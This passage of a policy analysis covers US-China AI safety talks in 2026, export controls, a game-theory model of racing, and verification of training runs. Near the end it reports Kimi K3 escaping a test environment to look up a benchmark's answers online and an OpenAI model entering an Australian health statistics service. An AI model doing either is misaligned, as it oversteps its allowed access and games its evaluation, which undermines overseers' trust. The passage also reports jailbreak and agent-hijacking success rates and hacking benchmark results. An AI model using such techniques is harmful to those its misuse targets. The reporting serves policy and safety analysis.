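The closer precedent for the AI channel is the telephone link that the Chinese and American defence ministries set up in 2008, which has a discouraging record. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have instead compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

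After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. High-level military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

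In 2023 the equipment worked, but the Chinese government refused the call because it saw answering as a political favour, which it would not grant to a country that had just shot down its balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way when relations are bad, which is when a warning matters most. A promise to acknowledge every alert within a few hours would help, but neither September text contains one. A written technical warning has an advantage over a call between ministers because the recipient can act on it without agreeing to talk.

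In September, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

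Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on rented computing. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. The second description is considerably narrower, because an AI system that shoots down a single drone makes a military decision without starting a major operation.

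Even the narrower version would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima commitment, while Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen talks does not mention military decisions. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. China has used almost the same words since it published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so repeating them was not a concession. China has not confirmed the military commitment, and the only evidence for it is one American official's description of a private conversation.

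The commitment's effect on American forces is also unclear. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set limits on autonomous warfare, so it could accept a similar limit from the president without contradicting itself. But Bessent did not mention any new military rule in his reported remarks.

Trump's own position is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but does not explain what these are. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a specific definition. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

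Yet Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. These statements are consistent if Trump accepts a few limits on governments' use of AI but opposes detailed rules for companies. But without a published definition, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement.

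### The November round and Miami

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November. Both September texts included a promise of another exchange, but EconoTimes reported that two days before the Shenzhen summit the governments had still not announced a separate date. Yonhap had interpreted the promise as a reference to the presidents' own meeting.

He Lifeng attended that meeting, as did the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the senior party officials Cai Qi and Huang Kunming. Bessent also made the trip, so the two men who had led the September talks could have discussed AI in Shenzhen, but no separate session appears in China's account of the summit. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. If so, the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected has probably not started.

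In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects that meeting to cover tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but mentions no plans for AI. The presidents could still use the meeting to name the offices that will send and receive alerts, which would not require either country to reveal anything about its models.

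## Whether the disputes prevent cooperation on AI safety

China and the United States have kept talking about AI risk despite their disputes over chips and copied models. Some American companies and officials argue that export controls and action against distillation make AI safer by protecting the lead of more careful developers. Critics reply that these measures push Chinese laboratories to take risks and give both sides more reason to hide what they know about dangerous models.

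### How much time a lead buys

A company well ahead of its competitors can delay a release to fix a safety problem without losing its place. Hansen calls for rules on distillation and Anthropic calls for tighter export controls, both to preserve such a lead. According to Seth, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said in July 2026 that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months, instead of six to nine, if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. That would mean distillation had roughly halved the lead, but Chhabra's reported remarks include no calculation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that ending the practice would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed its efficiency mainly to a change in how the company used reinforcement learning.

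*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. During this gap, the developers of the closed models can watch for misuse and ban customers, and defenders can use the models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an unrestricted equivalent.

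A few extra months are therefore valuable only if someone uses them to work on safety, which the American export rules do not require of the companies they protect.

There is less evidence that pressure makes Chinese laboratories careless. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the shortage of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune, but this doesn't show that Moonshot weakened its safety testing. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Z.ai competes with dozens of other Chinese laboratories, so it would have reasons to hurry even without American controls.

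### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study when competing developers neglect safety. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
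| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

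Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If both teams know these figures, the weaker one has nothing to lose by giving up all its precautions, which would raise its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can afford a safety level of only

s = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3

which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium for these values of µ and e is s = c ÷ 2. The stronger team then chooses 0.75 and still wins. If the teams do not know even their own capabilities, both choose complete safety. The last column of the table averages the risk over all the capabilities that the two teams might have.

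| What each team knows | Winner's safety in the example | Risk of disaster in the example | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

The stronger team wins every time, but it takes the fewest precautions when it knows its rival is close behind. More information can also reduce the danger. If e and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 67% when the teams know both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

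When both capabilities are known, the winner's safety is

s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage in capability. A bigger lead therefore makes the winner safer, as supporters of export controls argue, but greater enmity cancels the benefit. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.6. If export controls doubled both numbers, it would still choose 0.6.

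Several of the model's assumptions do not fit China and the United States. The model has a single race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, companies in both countries release new AI systems every few months, and a system well behind the leader can still help someone attack a hospital. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although training on human feedback has made AI systems both safer and more useful. The model's teams also cannot make agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way out of the equilibrium.

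The model's result about information applies only partly, because American and Chinese developers already know roughly how far apart they are. Anyone can test a system that is on sale, so sharing safety results for it would reveal little about the race, but a warning about an unreleased system could reveal much more. The model is therefore a reason to be careful with information about unreleased systems, but a weak reason to keep safety methods secret.

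### What tests of Chinese models found

American officials also object that Chinese open-weight models spread dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. Testers check safeguards by asking a model for harmful help, often using a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. They also try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails or documents the agents read.

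In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

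GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could hijack it. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of the 10 tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without stating a malicious purpose.

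CAISI's tests also serve a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to say that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". However, two non-profits found similar weaknesses. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test (The Next Web). *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that unskilled attackers could bypass DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, and that a jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.

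The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, also identified high risks in Chinese models but withheld most of the models' names. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind *Security Stress Test*, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two American models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can fix the models on their own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

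American models are better at hacking than Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks from 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

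| Test in July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

For these tests, the American models ran with some safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 ran unmodified, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A leading American model is therefore more dangerous if someone gets past its safeguards, but a Chinese one is easier to misuse.

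The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, Anthropic's filters would have kept out much of the hacking material. Even if that is right, the filters gave only temporary protection, because Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

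While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it released in October 2026 but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

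Moonshot tested how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate but left the model far ahead of Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker could download that model instead.

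Moonshot said it did not want open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability. It also said that defenders benefit from open access, and that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The last claim fits a later British test. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to rank them. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could breach a well-protected company's network.

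Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. By this measure, the restrictions gave about five months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills. The only limits on the open model are the ones its developer trained into it, and users can remove some of them. The United States therefore has a practical reason to work with Chinese developers on what to leave out of a model before its release.

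Moonshot made its cuts while Washington was accusing it of copying, so the dispute did not prevent this kind of restraint. But there is no common standard, and each company decides how much to remove. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open models. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse (The Next Web).

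### What rivals can share safely

Both sides worry that joint safety research will leak know-how. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint work in each of four fields would make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Field | Main danger | A safer way to cooperate |
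|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about models, chips or data centres | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a hidden way to cheat | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols: common procedures and standards | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | A partner uses the computers for other work or tampers with the software | Share general software for running tests |
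| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Testing methods reveal how to get more out of a model, or expose knowledge of cyberattacks | Test for false or biased answers, or study how reliable tests are |

The researchers judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, but did not rule out the other two. Evaluations are harder because testers have to draw out a model's full ability, and a government that shares a new technique for doing this may improve its rival's models. For example, testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products. The researchers relied on expert judgement, not measurement, and did not assess how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety.

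The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

A common definition of an AI incident would be similarly easy to share, and the two governments need one for their new warning channel. Bucknall and colleagues recommend also agreeing on which details to report and to whom. Both countries have relevant cases. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin, not long after an OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service. The governments could agree on how to classify such events without discussing how either model works.

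The distillation dispute makes other exchanges harder. An American company that explains how it detects suspicious customers also tells distillers what to avoid. Academic cooperation has been more durable, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. The count behind this ranking omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show whether the recent disputes have reduced joint work.

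### Trust and verification

An American official who has accused a Chinese laboratory of fraud will find it hard to defend an agreement that relies on the laboratory's word. Chinese officials have a similar problem with a government they accuse of trying to hold China back. But rivals can make agreements without much trust if each can check what the other does. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

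Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check because they need so many chips. One example is a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export list. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

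so the run needs about 29,000 chips. A developer could hardly hide that many in one place, though it could spread them over several sites. Fine-tuning a model on copied answers takes far fewer.

| Claim to check | Possible method | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a data centre has | Inspectors count them and spot-check shipments | The types of hardware, the security systems and their weaknesses |
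| How much computing a training run used | Devices in or beside the chips record their work | Details of the chip's design, unless the device works with any chip |
| What data a model learned from | An inspector repeats part of the training | The data, the training method and the model itself |
| Whether a test result is genuine | An auditor repeats the test or checks a cryptographic proof | The model's abilities and perhaps the test questions |

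For an inspector to repeat part of the training, the developer would have to save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector would choose an interval at random, rerun the training for that interval and check that it produced the next saved copy. Both governments would want this to happen on a computer that neither could secretly copy from. A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm the result without revealing the data. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues described secure methods for checking computing use as nascent, so a treaty could not yet rely on them.

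The disputes also give companies and governments reasons to refuse inspection. An accurate count of the chips in China would show Washington how well its export controls work and might expose smuggled chips. A record of training data could prove that a laboratory had distilled Claude, or that an American company had used pirated books. Chinese regulators, who were already suspicious of the H20, are unlikely to accept a monitoring device designed only by Americans. A promise not to punish companies for what inspectors find would help, but it would also weaken export-control enforcement.

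Some promises, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, are very hard to verify. The two governments still need some trust for those promises and for warnings about accidents, and accusations do more harm in these cases.

### Accusations and talks in 2026

If accusations made cooperation impossible, the talks should have stopped in 2026. Instead, meetings repeatedly followed new accusations or restrictions.

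| New accusation or restriction | Next meeting on AI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April: the White House accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation | 13 May: Trump's visit to Beijing begins, and the two presidents agree to start a dialogue | 20 days |
| 8 September: American agencies name six Chinese laboratories | 20 September: officials hold talks in New York | 12 days |
| 16 November: the United States restricts rented computing | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 3 days |

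This is good evidence that the disputes do not automatically end official talks, but they may still have harmed them. Nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the disputes. The presidents also had trade to discuss and would probably have met anyway, and adding AI to the agenda required little of them. The agreements from these meetings are thin, and fear of giving something away may be one reason.

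The disputes may also harm cooperation more among engineers and companies than among presidents. If a lawyer advises against a technical exchange with Zhipu, for example, that advice won't appear in any list of summits. Diplomacy can also hold back restrictions, as it did if Lutnick delayed action over Megaspeed for the sake of relations with China, which Trump suggested.

The Geneva talks of May 2024 achieved little even before American companies publicly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, so those accusations cannot be the only obstacle to cooperation. But the two governments were already in dispute over chips, so the talks do not show what they could achieve without a technology dispute. Trying to agree on a definition of an AI incident would be a better test. Neither government would have to reveal a secret, so fear of leaking technology would not convincingly explain a failure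 to agree.
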